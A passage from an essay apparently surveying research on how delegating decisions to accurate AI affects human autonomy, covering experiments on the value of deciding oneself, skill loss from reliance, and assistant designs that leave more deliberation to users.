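Guo and colleagues' reliance level would miss part of this, because it counts only disagreements. When λ is 0.4, the appropriate reliance level is still 1, and both the user who answers first and the user who hands everything over would reach it. But the user who hands everything over loses 26.4 points by never making a decision. To detect that loss, researchers would have to record whether the user had decided anything before seeing the AI's answer.

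A more accurate AI would raise the two thresholds by very different amounts. If the AI were always right, any disagreement would prove the user wrong, and overriding the AI would require a λ above 1. But not consulting the AI at all would require a λ of only 0.30, because the user alone is wrong 30% of the time. So even a perfect AI may not be worth consulting for a fairly competent person who cares enough about making the decision themselves and would lose that value by looking at the AI's answer.

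### How much do people pay to stay in control?

This discussion matters only if people care about more than results. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) tested whether they do, using pairs of participants in Zurich. In each pair, one person, the principal, started with the right to make a decision that affected both people's pay, and could keep that right or give it to the other, the agent. Whoever decided picked one of two projects and chose its chance of success, paying more for a higher chance.

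Principals delegated by setting a minimum chance of success. If the agent intended to choose at least that chance, the agent got to decide. The minimum shows where the principal was indifferent between deciding and delegating.

For example, suppose a principal would choose a 50% chance of success. In one of the games, they would get 195 points for success and 75 for failure after paying for that chance, or 135 on average. If the agent decided, the principal would pay nothing and get at least 190 points for success and 100 for failure. A principal who cared only about average winnings would delegate to any agent who offered at least a 39% chance of success. If they required the agent to offer 50%, they would delegate only when it was worth at least 145 points on average, which implies that they valued control at about 10 points.

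Some principals may have disliked risk or cared about the agent's pay. To allow for this, Bartling and colleagues later showed them the two gambles that their choices implied, one for keeping control and one for delegating at the minimum. Without telling the principals where the gambles came from, they asked what certain sum each was worth. If control had no value in itself, principals should have valued the two equally.

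On average, the 69 principals valued the delegation gambles 16.7% more than the control gambles, which means they had demanded that much extra before giving up control. The difference was positive for 83% of them and appeared in all ten versions of the game. It roughly doubled when the researchers doubled the payoffs, so people weren't just attaching a small fixed sum to being in charge. The gap in average winnings was smaller, at 7.1%, so the size of the premium depends quite a lot on how one measures it.

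In the games with lower payoffs, the premium was about 19 points, and success with the principal's preferred project paid 132 points more than failure on average. That makes λ roughly 0.14, which is too low to justify ignoring the insurance AI but high enough to justify ignoring one that was right 80% of the time. However, the agents in these games were people, and participants might care more or less about keeping a decision if the alternative were giving it to an AI.

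Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy*, used a simpler method with 1,395 people online. They first found two gambles that each person liked about equally, so choosing between them could hardly improve the result. They then asked what the person would pay to choose instead of letting someone else do it. On average, participants still paid 4% to 5% of what the decision was worth. But only 54.4% would pay anything to choose, and 26.5% would pay to have someone else choose.

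These figures probably understate how much people value making larger decisions themselves. Choosing between two equally attractive gambles reveals almost nothing about a person, so it has little of the demonstrative value that Scanlon attached to choosing presents and careers. We can't conclude from the figures that a teacher would give up only 5% of a job's value to choose it herself.

### Does the preference carry over to AI?

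Why people value control affects whether they would want to keep decisions from an AI as well as from other people. Someone who enjoys power over other people gains none by overruling an AI. Someone who wants to be free of other people's interference might even prefer an AI to a human agent. But someone who wants to rely on themselves has the same reason to keep a decision from an AI as from a person.

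*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) tested these three motives in experiments in France and Japan. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, and the only significant motive was self-reliance. Bartling and colleagues' results also count against the desire for power as a motive, because their principals valued control less when their interests conflicted most with the agent's. This is some reason to expect people to value making decisions themselves even when an AI has no conflicting interests.

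Irlenbusch (2026) surveys more direct experimental evidence in *Human Trust in AI*. In Ivanova-Stenzel's 2025 work, participants underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than they were. Ivanova-Stenzel suggests that what looks like distrust of algorithms may be reluctance to give up authority to anyone. In an earlier study with Tolksdorf, showing people how well an AI performed made them rely on it more but rarely removed their wish for control.

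These participants relied on the AI too little by the usual measures, but if λ is part of the payoff, some of them may have relied on it to the right degree. However, Irlenbusch also describes a 2026 study by Dargnies and colleagues, in which managers made hiring decisions themselves instead of delegating them to a better algorithm, because they overestimated their own ability. They delegated more after seeing their errors. An overconfident person and one who values deciding can behave the same way, so a refusal to delegate isn't enough to establish λ. Bartling and colleagues' method could help distinguish the two if an AI took the agent's place, because it compares gambles whose odds participants know.

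Keeping control can also improve results. According to Irlenbusch, Bianchi and Brière found in 2026 that automated investment advice worked best when investors were free to ignore it, because that freedom kept them engaged. This benefit is a reason to leave people in charge, but it belongs in the accuracy term, not in λ.

People sometimes want an AI to decide because they would rather not decide themselves. In two experiments by Hüholt and Szech (2026), participants faced moral choices that affected real donations, and delegated them to an AI more often than to another person. Irlenbusch thinks they were offloading responsibility. If so, their λ for these choices was probably negative, like Scanlon's in the case of the friend and the stranger. Yet Hills and Howell thought moral choices were among the ones people had most reason to make for themselves.

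### Does wanting to decide make it harmful not to?

The experiments show that many people want to make decisions themselves, but not that they're worse off when they don't. People can want control out of vanity, or not want it when they should. Scanlon distinguishes the value a person actually attaches to a choice, which is all the experiments measure, from the value they should attach to it, given what else they care about and how well they choose.

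Freundt and colleagues found no relationship between what their participants would pay to choose and their scores on a standard questionnaire about autonomy, or on questionnaires about belief in their own abilities and their sense of control over their lives. So a person who would pay nothing to choose between two gambles may feel as much in charge of their life as someone who would pay a lot.

The evidence does support a weaker conclusion, that someone who would pay to make a decision loses something they wanted if they don't get to make it, even if the result is the same. Anyone who thinks people are worse off when they don't get what they want should count this as a harm, though perhaps a small one. But this explains disempowerment only for people who mind it, and someone who happily lets an accurate AI make all their decisions may not.

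### When habit lowers λ

Suppose the figures in the table describe someone choosing where to go on their days off, with a λ of 0.7. At first they do best by deciding alone, which is worth 140 points per 100 decisions. A friend persuades them to let the AI choose for a year, and they get used to not thinking about it. Their λ falls to 0.1. With this new λ, letting the AI choose is worth 90 points and deciding alone only 80, so under the framework they should keep letting the AI choose.

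The fall in λ never appears as a loss. Handing over decisions leaves this person 50 points worse off by their original value of λ, but 10 points better off by their final one. The example of the newcomers who got used to quiet streets has the same problem, but it is worse here in one respect, because λ was supposed to represent the loss from not deciding, and it shrinks as people get used to that loss.

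Scanlon suggests one way to avoid this problem. He points out that moral arguments usually rely on a "normalized" value, a rough standard for how much each kind of choice matters to people in general. For example, we treat being able to choose what to wear and whom to live with as very important, even though some people wouldn't agree. With a normalized λ, someone who had stopped caring about a choice could still count as having lost something.

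But the same standard would also count someone who had never cared about the choice as harmed. Scanlon admits that justifying such standards is difficult, and he uses them to assess general principles and institutions, not the lives of particular people. A fall in λ isn't always bad either. Someone who used to spend a week agonising over which toaster to buy, and now accepts the first good recommendation, has probably stopped wasting time. A normalized value for buying toasters might be low enough to reflect this, but someone would first have to decide how low, and experiments on what people will pay can't determine that.

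### Can deciding for oneself have a price?

λ also requires that people can trade deciding for themselves against being right. But Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, argues that they sometimes can't compare the two, and so can't know whether the independence condition holds. She imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about the toys can easily accept the board's rule. But if setting such a rule were an important exercise of a member's autonomy, they might be unable to tell whether setting it themselves mattered more than having the better rule.

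Raz anticipates this objection and accepts part of it. He thinks deciding for oneself and deciding correctly can often be compared, because the value of deciding for oneself comes partly from ordinary reasons. Parents who let a child choose badly can weigh the bad choice against what the child learns from it. But he concedes that in other cases there may be no answer to which matters more, and so none to whether a person should follow the authority.

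The experiments don't settle this. People put a price on control when choosing between gambles, so λ makes sense for at least some decisions. They would probably put a price on choosing their own insurance plan too. But they may not be able to name one for choosing a spouse, and a number they gave under pressure might not mean much.

For some decisions the problem may be that the formula adds the two values together. Adding them implies that a large enough gain in accuracy can always make up for not deciding. If a marriage is valuable only when the partners chose each other, being right and deciding for oneself should be multiplied instead:

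payoff = (1 if the choice is right, otherwise 0) × (1 if the person made it, otherwise 0)

Under this formula, a person who is right 70% of the time gets 0.70 by choosing and nothing by letting someone else choose, even an AI that is never wrong. That is too severe for most decisions, since a cheap insurance plan is still cheap when someone else picks it. But the formula describes choosing a present or a spouse better than any value of λ does. A researcher could use it in Guo and colleagues' framework if they knew which decisions it applied to.

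Neither formula works well when a person owes it to someone else to make the decision themselves. If Susienka is right that a judge must take responsibility for a sentence, the judge can't settle the matter by reporting that their own λ is low, because the defendant's claim on the judge doesn't depend on how much the judge enjoys judging.

Both formulas also treat each decision separately, so handing over the hundredth decision counts as no greater a loss than handing over the first. Raz would probably disagree, because he thinks people aren't fully themselves if agents, machines or superiors make too many of their decisions.

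## Do many justified delegations add up to more agency or less?

Raz may be right that people aren't fully themselves when others make too many of their decisions. But people who delegated nothing would have little time left for the decisions they care about. A long series of delegations might therefore increase someone's agency or reduce it, even if each one was justified.

### The case for handing over a lot

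*Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) studies the strategies people adopt in advance to avoid ordinary decisions or make them easier. Choosing such a strategy is a second-order decision. A parent might make it a rule to buckle the children into the back seat, someone unsure about marriage might first take the smaller step of moving in with their partner, and someone facing a hard question might leave it to a wise friend. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think rational people try to minimise the combined burden of making decisions and getting them wrong. Delegating to someone with good judgement can reduce both.

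Several of Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's reservations about delegation apply mainly to human delegates. A delegate takes on the effort that the other person avoids, which can be unfair, as when a husband leaves every decision about the household to his wife. Reliable delegates can also be hard to find. An accurate AI that works only for its user largely avoids these problems, but the user can still be accused of abdicating responsibility. Their example is a parent who leaves the other parent to deal with their child's drinking, and leaving it to an AI seems no better.

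In *Second-Order Agency*, Sunstein (2024) argues that deciding when to decide is a way of exercising agency. He says that choosing can be an immense burden, and that forcing people to choose when they would rather not, which he calls "choice-requiring paternalism", overrides a choice they have already made. His argument fits the view of Sharma and colleagues that deference is not in itself disempowering.

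Accurate help can also make people better at pursuing what they want. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues imagine algorithms as thought partners that bring people closer to the choices they would make with their most considered judgment and all the available information. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes AI "Choice Engines" that make up for missing information and for biases that seriously harm people later, while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Koralus's warning that people may lose agency without AI applies particularly to those who have to compete with others who use it.

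### What daily users report

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 51 people who used chatbots every day whether using AI had changed what they could do. The Google-funded study ran between April and July 2025 in New York (18 participants), Singapore (19) and Berlin (14). Participants recorded short videos about three recent experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. The researchers interviewed 12 of them again online.

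Participants most often reported a stronger sense of being able to shape their own lives. Beacock and colleagues sort these gains into five kinds: completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people, and navigating institutions. A flight attendant in Germany had become a DJ because AI made up for skills she lacked. Koh, a parent in Singapore, hadn't known what to ask about support for a son with autism, and now felt able to judge whether clinicians were any good. Gains in navigating institutions, like Koh's, were less common than the other kinds.

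People with unstable lives tended to report the largest gains. Angela, who was working several jobs and had recently lost a parent, credited a chatbot with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher with many friends and interests, mostly used AI to save time at work. Isaac, who had felt in control of his life since childhood, noticed no change. We would expect this if help adds most to the agency of people who had little support before.

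But people can feel more capable without being more capable. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and the self, distinguishes perceived autonomy from material autonomy, which means having real authority to decide and the practical capacity to use it. Interviews are a good way to study perceived autonomy, but they provide only people's own accounts of their material autonomy. Angela's account doesn't show whether her manager would have kept the job if she had never used a chatbot. The interview study had no comparison group, and because it recruited daily users, it probably missed many people who had tried AI and found it useless or harmful.

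Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory or may reduce what people can do later. Travis was relieved to have help with data analysis, but had recently caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. Lila doubted herself before she used AI, and came to believe that whatever ChatGPT wrote was much better than anything she could write.

The study is also only indirect evidence about accurate AI. Rhonda's chatbot promised her a presentation for investors and failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt AI had taken her from fulfilling 60% of her potential to more than 80%. If people feel this way about an unreliable assistant, they would probably feel at least as good about a reliable one. But their feelings evidently depend on much more than accuracy, so those feelings are a poor guide to whether someone relies on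 AI the right amount.

### A week of decisions

The interviews don't show how many decisions the participants still made for themselves. This matters because each delegation can be justified on its own even though all of them together leave a person deciding very little.

Suppose someone makes 50 decisions a week that take some thought. For simplicity, suppose each has a best answer and the AI is equally accurate at all of them. As before, a correct answer is worth 1 and making the decision oneself is worth λ. The person hands over a kind of decision when the AI's accuracy exceeds their own by more than λ.

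| Kind of decision | Number per week | Person's accuracy | λ | AI accuracy needed to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and subscriptions | 2 | 70% | 0 | Above 70% |
| Journeys and errands | 12 | 80% | 0 | Above 80% |
| Food and shopping | 14 | 75% | 0.10 | Above 85% |
| Routine messages at work | 12 | 85% | 0.05 | Above 90% |
| Free time | 6 | 75% | 0.20 | Above 95% |
| Friends and family | 4 | 80% | 0.30 | Never enough |

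When the AI is right 72% of the time, the person hands over only the bills. At 82% it also plans the commute and Saturday's errands, and at 87% it decides what's for dinner. At 92% it answers routine messages from colleagues. At 96% it picks Friday's film and Sunday's walk, and the person makes 4 of the 50 decisions.

Each delegation counts as an improvement. The person now gets about 47 decisions right each week instead of 39. Even after subtracting the value of the decisions they no longer make, they are better off by nearly 5 points. If each decision used to take five minutes, they also save almost four hours.

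Those four hours matter to the positive case because the number of decisions in a life isn't fixed. The person might start a choir and have to choose songs, singers and a place to rehearse. They would then have exchanged decisions about groceries for ones they find more interesting. But if the AI is also better at choosing songs, and by enough to outweigh λ, then under the same rule they should hand over that choice too.

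One way to take the total into account is to let λ rise as a person has fewer decisions left. When the AI reaches 96%, handing over decisions about free time gains 0.21 correct answers per decision and gives up 0.20 in the value of deciding for oneself, so delegation is only just justified. If each of the last ten decisions were worth an extra 0.10 because so few are left, the person would give up 0.30 per decision by delegating, so they would keep these decisions. This treats autonomy partly as a condition of the whole person and not only of particular acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* draws this distinction.

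The result still depends on the order in which the AI improves. If it had mastered planning free time first, while the person was still making all their other decisions, they would have delegated that planning. They would later have stopped delegating with ten decisions left by keeping six work messages a week, which they care about less than their free time. To avoid this, they would need to reconsider all their delegations together.

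Lost practice makes the problem worse. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay criticising Sunstein's Choice Engines, describes a ratchet in which deferring weakens people's judgment, which then gives them more reason to defer. In the example, an AI that is right 94% of the time isn't quite accurate enough to take over choices about free time when the person is right 75% of the time, but it is if lack of practice lowers the person's accuracy to 73%. Their reliance is calibrated both before and after, because calibration compares the AI's accuracy with the person's current accuracy, not with what it would be if they practised more.

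Some evidence suggests that skills fade in this way. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, cite a study of doctors who had routinely used AI during colonoscopies for several months. Their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell in procedures without AI. *Brave New Nudge* cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on a later exam without it. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence as a whole isn't conclusive, since much of it is correlational. Neither study was limited to people who relied on AI to the right degree, so both provide only indirect evidence about calibrated reliance.

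Nobody seems to have measured how far any of this has gone in ordinary life. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) sensibly points out that researchers need to find out where people delegate instead of assuming that they do.

### Would a perfectly aligned AI still take over people's decisions?

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people could end up deciding almost nothing even if AI always acted in their best interests. The argument has four premises:

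1. Losing autonomy is a harm that no reward can make up for.
2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for themselves is illogical because it only makes their lives worse.
4. Institutions will come to prefer AI's decisions and resist human ones.

People would then face a "catch-22": they could assert their agency and do worse, or submit and do better.

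The second premise is the easiest to accept. Krook's evidence includes exam results and insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. AI has improved a great deal since then.

The first and third premises conflict. If nothing can make up for lost autonomy, then handing over decisions to get better results is illogical. Krook could reply that nobody loses their autonomy by letting an AI choose dinner. Each delegation takes away so little autonomy that the better result outweighs the loss, and only the total loss is too great for any reward. That would make the argument consistent, but people could then avoid the harm by stopping before the total loss gets too large. The person in the example does stop, because they value decisions about friends and family enough to keep making them themselves, even though the AI is never wrong.

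The fourth premise matters most, because it would close off that way out. Krook compares life under such an AI to slavery, which slave owners defended by claiming that slaves were happy. Another comparison is with a conservatorship, in which a court puts a guardian in charge of someone's affairs. Britney Spears's father controlled her money, work and daily schedule under one for 13 years, although she performed around the world for much of that time.

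Both comparisons involve people who weren't free to leave. Spears lost both the decisions themselves and the power to choose who made them. A user who can cancel an assistant still has that power. The comparisons would fit much better if employers, insurers or courts stopped accepting decisions that people had made without AI. Krook says something like this already happens on social media platforms that ignore which accounts people follow and show them whatever is most engaging. But those platforms are serving their own interests, so we can't learn much from them about a perfectly aligned AI.

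An AI acting in people's best interests also might not take every decision it was offered. If autonomy is among those interests, it would sometimes hand decisions back. But a user who had asked for an answer could then complain that being made to choose is itself paternalistic, an objection known as choice-requiring paternalism. To avoid taking too many decisions or handing back too many, the AI would have to know how much autonomy the user should want, which may differ from how much they ask for.

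### Would the person endorse the whole pattern?

We could let the person answer that question. In *Personal Autonomy*, Vice (1999) sets out the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's two conditions for autonomy and argues that they are not enough. The conditions are that people identify with their desires and values after critical reflection, and that nothing has influenced that reflection in a way that makes it alien to them. Someone applying this to delegation would look at their whole week, with its 4 decisions and 46 delegations, and ask whether they want to live like that.

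People can reach different answers with this test. A novelist might gladly hand over everything except the novel, while someone who loves running a household might hate to hand over the shopping. The test also covers all of a person's delegations together, rather than one at a time.

The main difficulty is that years of reliance may have produced the endorsement. Koralus points out that if AI helps with enough decisions, it could shape the criteria people use to judge their options, including whether to keep using it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI could serve someone's stated goal while making them less able to revise it.

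We can't solve this by rejecting every endorsement that AI has influenced, because something has influenced all of our preferences. Kanwal and Tran note that public health programmes deliberately try to change people's wish to smoke, partly because addiction and misinformation helped create it. Few people would say that a former smoker's wish to stay off cigarettes is inauthentic because a clinic encouraged it. Dworkin's second condition is supposed to separate good influences from bad ones, but we can't tell from it which kind a helpful assistant is. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2020) describes a requirement that people not endorse their values under conditions that effectively prevent reflection. That would exclude some victims of oppression, but a contented user with four spare hours a week has plenty of opportunity to reflect.

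Margondai and colleagues propose a more specific way to identify suspect endorsements. They call it "preference inversion" when someone prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task adequately alone, and discounts or denies the loss. If the person either keeps the ability or recognises accurately what they have given up, the delegation is rational. This test would identify someone who insists they could still plan a week's meals but can't. It's less clear what to conclude about someone who admits they can no longer choose a film and doesn't mind. They may have made a good trade, or they may be discounting the loss because they've got used to it. To tell which, we would need to answer the original question of what the ability was worth.

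Asking people before they start delegating has the opposite problem, since they don't yet know what they would do with the free time. Asking them during a break from AI might help, but they would be out of practice. Margondai and colleagues expect such people to find the uncertainty of deciding alone hard to tolerate, so disliking the break wouldn't show that they were better off delegating. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so a longer break would be a fairer trial, but few people would volunteer for months of worse decisions.

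### Do they keep the decisions that matter most to them?

Someone might instead ask which decisions a person keeps. The person in the example still makes all the decisions about friends and family, and may reasonably think these 4 matter more than the other 46 combined. This test doesn't treat choosing a bus route as equal to choosing a career. It also explains why a chief executive with a driver, a cook and a secretary doesn't seem disempowered.

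The test depends, however, on which decisions the person considers central, and habit can shrink that list, just as it can lower λ. Someone could then pass the test after giving up decisions they once thought important. Fixing the list in advance would prevent this, but it would also prevent people from revising it for good reasons.

Small decisions can also prepare people for large ones. *Brave New Nudge* quotes John Stuart Mill's claim that our mental and moral powers, like our muscles, improve only with use. People may choose a career only a few times in their lives. If they have let an AI choose their hobbies, holidays and evening classes, they may still make that choice themselves but know little about what they enjoy. The essay offers no evidence of how much practice people need, and judging family matters may take different skills from choosing groceries. Still, a person could pass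 this test and then make their central decisions badly.

The test can also be too strict. Someone in shock after a death may ask a sister to arrange the whole funeral. They have given up a decision that matters a great deal to them, but most people would think this a good use of their agency.

### Do they still review the choice to delegate?

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit point out that people can keep control of a delegate by treating it as an adviser or by keeping the power to end the arrangement. This suggests checking whether someone still reviews the decisions they have handed over. The person in the example might spend half an hour each month reviewing all six kinds of decision, and take back those about free time because they had too few others left to make.

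Reviewing takes much less effort than deciding everything, and it doesn't require a fixed list of central decisions. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* makes a similar point about pilots, who let the autopilot carry out corrections but still know how to fly. The essay suggests that people in such cases lose autonomy when the system acts but recover it by designing and overseeing the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a comparable standard to society, counting dependence on AI as permanent disempowerment only if people also lose the practical ability to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements.

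The power to revise has to be practical for individuals too. Yang argues that having the final choice over whether to use an AI's output doesn't by itself give people control over the action the AI carries out. Someone who never presses the cancel button may be satisfied, or may be unable to imagine managing without the assistant. A pilot who has forgotten how to fly can review the autopilot every month but has no real alternative to it.

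Some philosophers would require only that people be able to review their delegations. Christman reports that Dworkin later stopped requiring people to identify with their desires and instead required, among other things, that they be able to ask whether they do. This would spare people constant self-examination, but someone who could question their delegations and hasn't done so for 20 years would meet this requirement.

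Even people who regularly review what they delegate face a further problem. Deciding what to delegate is itself a decision, and an AI with good records of someone's mistakes could become better at it than they are. It might correctly tell them which decisions to hand over, which to keep for practice and when to take one back. The rule that justified their other delegations would then justify delegating this decision too, unless they put a high enough value on making it themselves. They would have reason to, because if they handed over the review as well, their remaining decisions would not determine how much they delegated.

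## What can an assistant do differently without becoming less accurate?

People who want to keep some decisions for themselves can hand fewer of them to an AI. They could also keep consulting it about everything if it helped them differently. An assistant that has worked out the best answer doesn't have to start with it, and researchers have proposed several designs that leave more of the work to the user.

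Suppose the teacher asks her assistant whether to take the job in the other town. It might reply: "Decline it. You'd have $300 less a month after rent and live two hours from your mother, which outweighs a five-year wait for promotion at your current school."

It could also use the same facts differently: "If you take the job, you'll have $300 a month less after rent and live two hours from your mother. If you stay, you'll probably wait five years for promotion. Which of these would you find hardest to live with? What would the school have to change for you to say yes?"

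The two replies are equally accurate about money, distance and promotion. But the teacher can accept the verdict without weighing these things herself, whereas answering the questions would involve weighing them, and her family would learn from her answers what mattered to her. The questions also leave out the assistant's view that she should decline, which she might want to know. If the assistant is usually right about such things and she often isn't, she may choose worse without its view. So an assistant can say only accurate things and still make its users' decisions less accurate.

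### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a design called evaluative AI. The tool may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones to consider, but it doesn't normally recommend one. The user picks an option and asks for the evidence for and against it, or for the evidence that favours it over another option. For example, a doctor who suspects pneumonia would see which features of a scan fit pneumonia better and which fit heart failure better. The design is mainly meant to preserve the user's deliberation, though suggesting new options could also widen the range the user considers.

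Early tests of this approach had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which people made more accurate decisions with this kind of help than with a recommendation and an explanation. They followed bad advice less often but rejected good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), however, reports an experiment in which decisions didn't improve significantly and participants made little use of the evidence they were shown.

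A more recent trial separately measured how people did when the AI was right. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a mock social network and pick the law each post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one law that the AI recommended, with a short explanation, and the rest saw arguments for and against several laws. Everyone with AI help got accurate help on one illegal post and misleading help on another.

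| | Recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference of 4.7 percentage points when the AI was right could easily be due to chance. But the trial couldn't show that the two designs differed in accuracy by less than five points.

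If we take the figures at face value, the better design depends on how often the AI is right. Call that probability p. If people always responded as they did here, their expected accuracy would be:

recommendation: 0.867p + 0.46(1 − p)

arguments: 0.82p + 0.74(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 0.86. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, people would choose correctly in about 86% of cases with recommendations and 82% with arguments. These figures are rough, because the participants had no chance to learn how reliable their AI was. People who knew it was right 99% of the time would presumably follow its recommendations more often. The clearest benefit of arguments in this trial was protection against the AI's mistakes, and that benefit shrinks as mistakes become rarer.

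Participants also had to explain in writing why each post was illegal, which bears on ownership. Trained coders' ratings of these explanations did not differ reliably among the three groups, so the study does not show that reading arguments on both sides helped people give better reasons. Sekwenz and colleagues point out that the reporting form already made everyone mark the relevant legal elements, which may have hidden a difference.

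An assistant's design can also affect how people judge without affecting how often they are right. In Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Those who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. But people who got recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, while people who only explored evidence kept about the same standard as people with no AI.

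Recommendations made participants more willing to say that a theme was present, even when they could also explore other interpretations, so adding arguments to a verdict may not cancel its influence. Benk and Miller's term for this shift, "hidden bias", seems too strong because people without AI were already very reluctant to say so. They scored about 1.16 on a scale where 0 is neutral, and a plain recommendation moved people only about 0.19 towards neutral. The AI was right only 70% of the time, so this is indirect evidence about accurate AI.

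### Asking for the user's view first

An assistant can still give its recommendation but ask what the user thinks first, which need not reduce accuracy. In the insurance example, a user who answers first and switches whenever the AI disagrees gets 90 of 100 comparisons right, the same as a user who leaves them all to the AI, but makes 66 of the decisions themselves.

It might in practice, because people who have committed to an answer may be slow to give it up. If this user kept their own answer in a random fifth of the disagreements, they would get 86 comparisons right instead of 90.

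In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this design by asking 398 people to write an essay about the four-day working week. One group could have a chatbot write text from the start. Another began with a chatbot set up as a tutor, and their draft had to contain a position and at least one argument for it before they could switch to a chatbot that would write for them. Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages for errors without AI help.

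The group that began with the tutor spent 4.8 minutes longer writing but 4.8 minutes less checking the passages, so the two tasks together took the same time. They rated the effort at 5.15 out of 7, compared with 4.47. Text copied from the AI made up 27% of their final essays, compared with 47% in the group with immediate access. About half of those who unlocked the writing chatbot never asked it for anything.

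These results suggest that people deliberated more, but not that they felt more ownership. The groups didn't differ significantly in how satisfied they were, how much control they felt or how comfortable they would be publishing the essay under their own name. Comfort with publishing is a crude measure of ownership, since someone may be happy to publish an essay they couldn't defend.

A simple delay may have much of the same effect as requiring people to make an argument first. Su and colleagues gave another group the writing chatbot after a similar delay, whether or not they had written anything. Of these 60 people, 16 still had an empty page when they got access, yet the group's essays contained about as little AI text as those of the group that had to make an argument first. They took nearly three minutes longer than that group to check the passages. The comparison is less secure because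 the researchers recruited them later instead of assigning them at random with the others. An essay on the working week also has no correct answer, so the whole experiment is indirect evidence about accurate advice.

Asking people for their own ideas first might also help them consider more options. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which writers who came up with ideas alone before getting AI help had more original ideas than those who had help from the start. Before the assistant suggests anything, the teacher could list what she might ask the school for. But if she can think only of accepting or declining, the assistant would still have to suggest the four-day week.

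### Questions, warnings and counterarguments

Some designs keep the AI's recommendation but make it harder to accept without thinking. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two. A reflection machine presents the user with questions, such as why the system reached its conclusion, whether there is another explanation, or what the system may have missed about the patient. A defeater is a built-in warning. An undercutting defeater warns that the data behind a recommendation may be unreliable, for instance because a scan is blurred. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as blood results that fit another disease better.

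Reflection machines are meant to protect deliberation and ownership. Jovchevski and colleagues admit that the machines can't guarantee either, since staff may learn to click through the questions as they do with other checklists. The researchers suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that depend on what the user has said. They also accept that there may be no time for this in an emergency, and that too many defeaters could overwhelm people or lead them to ignore all of them. The researchers don't test either design.

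They propose both as remedies for overtrust, so part of their argument doesn't apply when trust is correct. Undercutting defeaters are still useful because they help a calibrated user recognise when an accurate system is less reliable than usual. Rebutting defeaters are harder to defend. If an AI is right 99% of the time and always shows evidence for another conclusion, that evidence will favour a wrong answer at least 99% of the time. Reflection machines could avoid this by asking about the user's priorities instead of suggesting that the AI is mistaken. That would help the teacher find her own reasons without making her doubt a correct figure for her rent.

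Malone and colleagues propose reversing the roles through adversarial collaboration, in which the person makes the first recommendation and the AI looks for weaknesses in it. The AI might present contrary evidence, reinterpret the person's evidence or make the best case for the alternative. After several rounds, the person decides. Malone and colleagues adapted the idea from Daniel Kahneman's proposal that scientists who disagree should design experiments together. Adversarial collaboration mostly addresses ownership, because the expert has to form a judgment, defend it and answer for the result. The researchers argue that it also protects experts' jobs, since the AI isn't designed to do the same task.

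It may be difficult for an AI to challenge people's choices without revealing which option it favors. Suppose a broker picks the cheaper of two plans 85% of the time, with help from an AI that could do so 90% of the time. If the AI argues against every choice, 85% of its arguments will be against the right plan. If it argues only when it disagrees, the broker can tell which plan it favors by whether it objects. If their errors are independent, the AI will be right in about 61% of these disagreements. A broker who notices this and can't judge the objections should switch every time, and would therefore still be deferring to the AI.

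The arrangement makes more sense when the person knows things the AI doesn't. Malone and colleagues give the example of a nurse who knows whether a patient is likely to keep up with a treatment. The AI's objections could lead the nurse to mention facts that change the answer. The researchers recommend ordinary collaboration where accuracy matters most, and they don't report testing their design.

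### Prompting instead of telling

An assistant giving moral advice can also either give an answer or help someone find it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare being told by a friend that it's raining with having the friend point at the window. The person learns that it's raining either way, but in the second case they see it for themselves.

They distinguish authority machines, which give moral advice for people to follow, from inspiration machines, which help people make up their own minds. At a restaurant, an authority machine might tell someone to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, while an inspiration machine might ask why they would choose the pizza. Inspiration machines are meant to protect deliberation and strengthen people's motivation to act well, which following advice may leave unchanged. They favour "Socratic" advisers,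 which question users in conversation.

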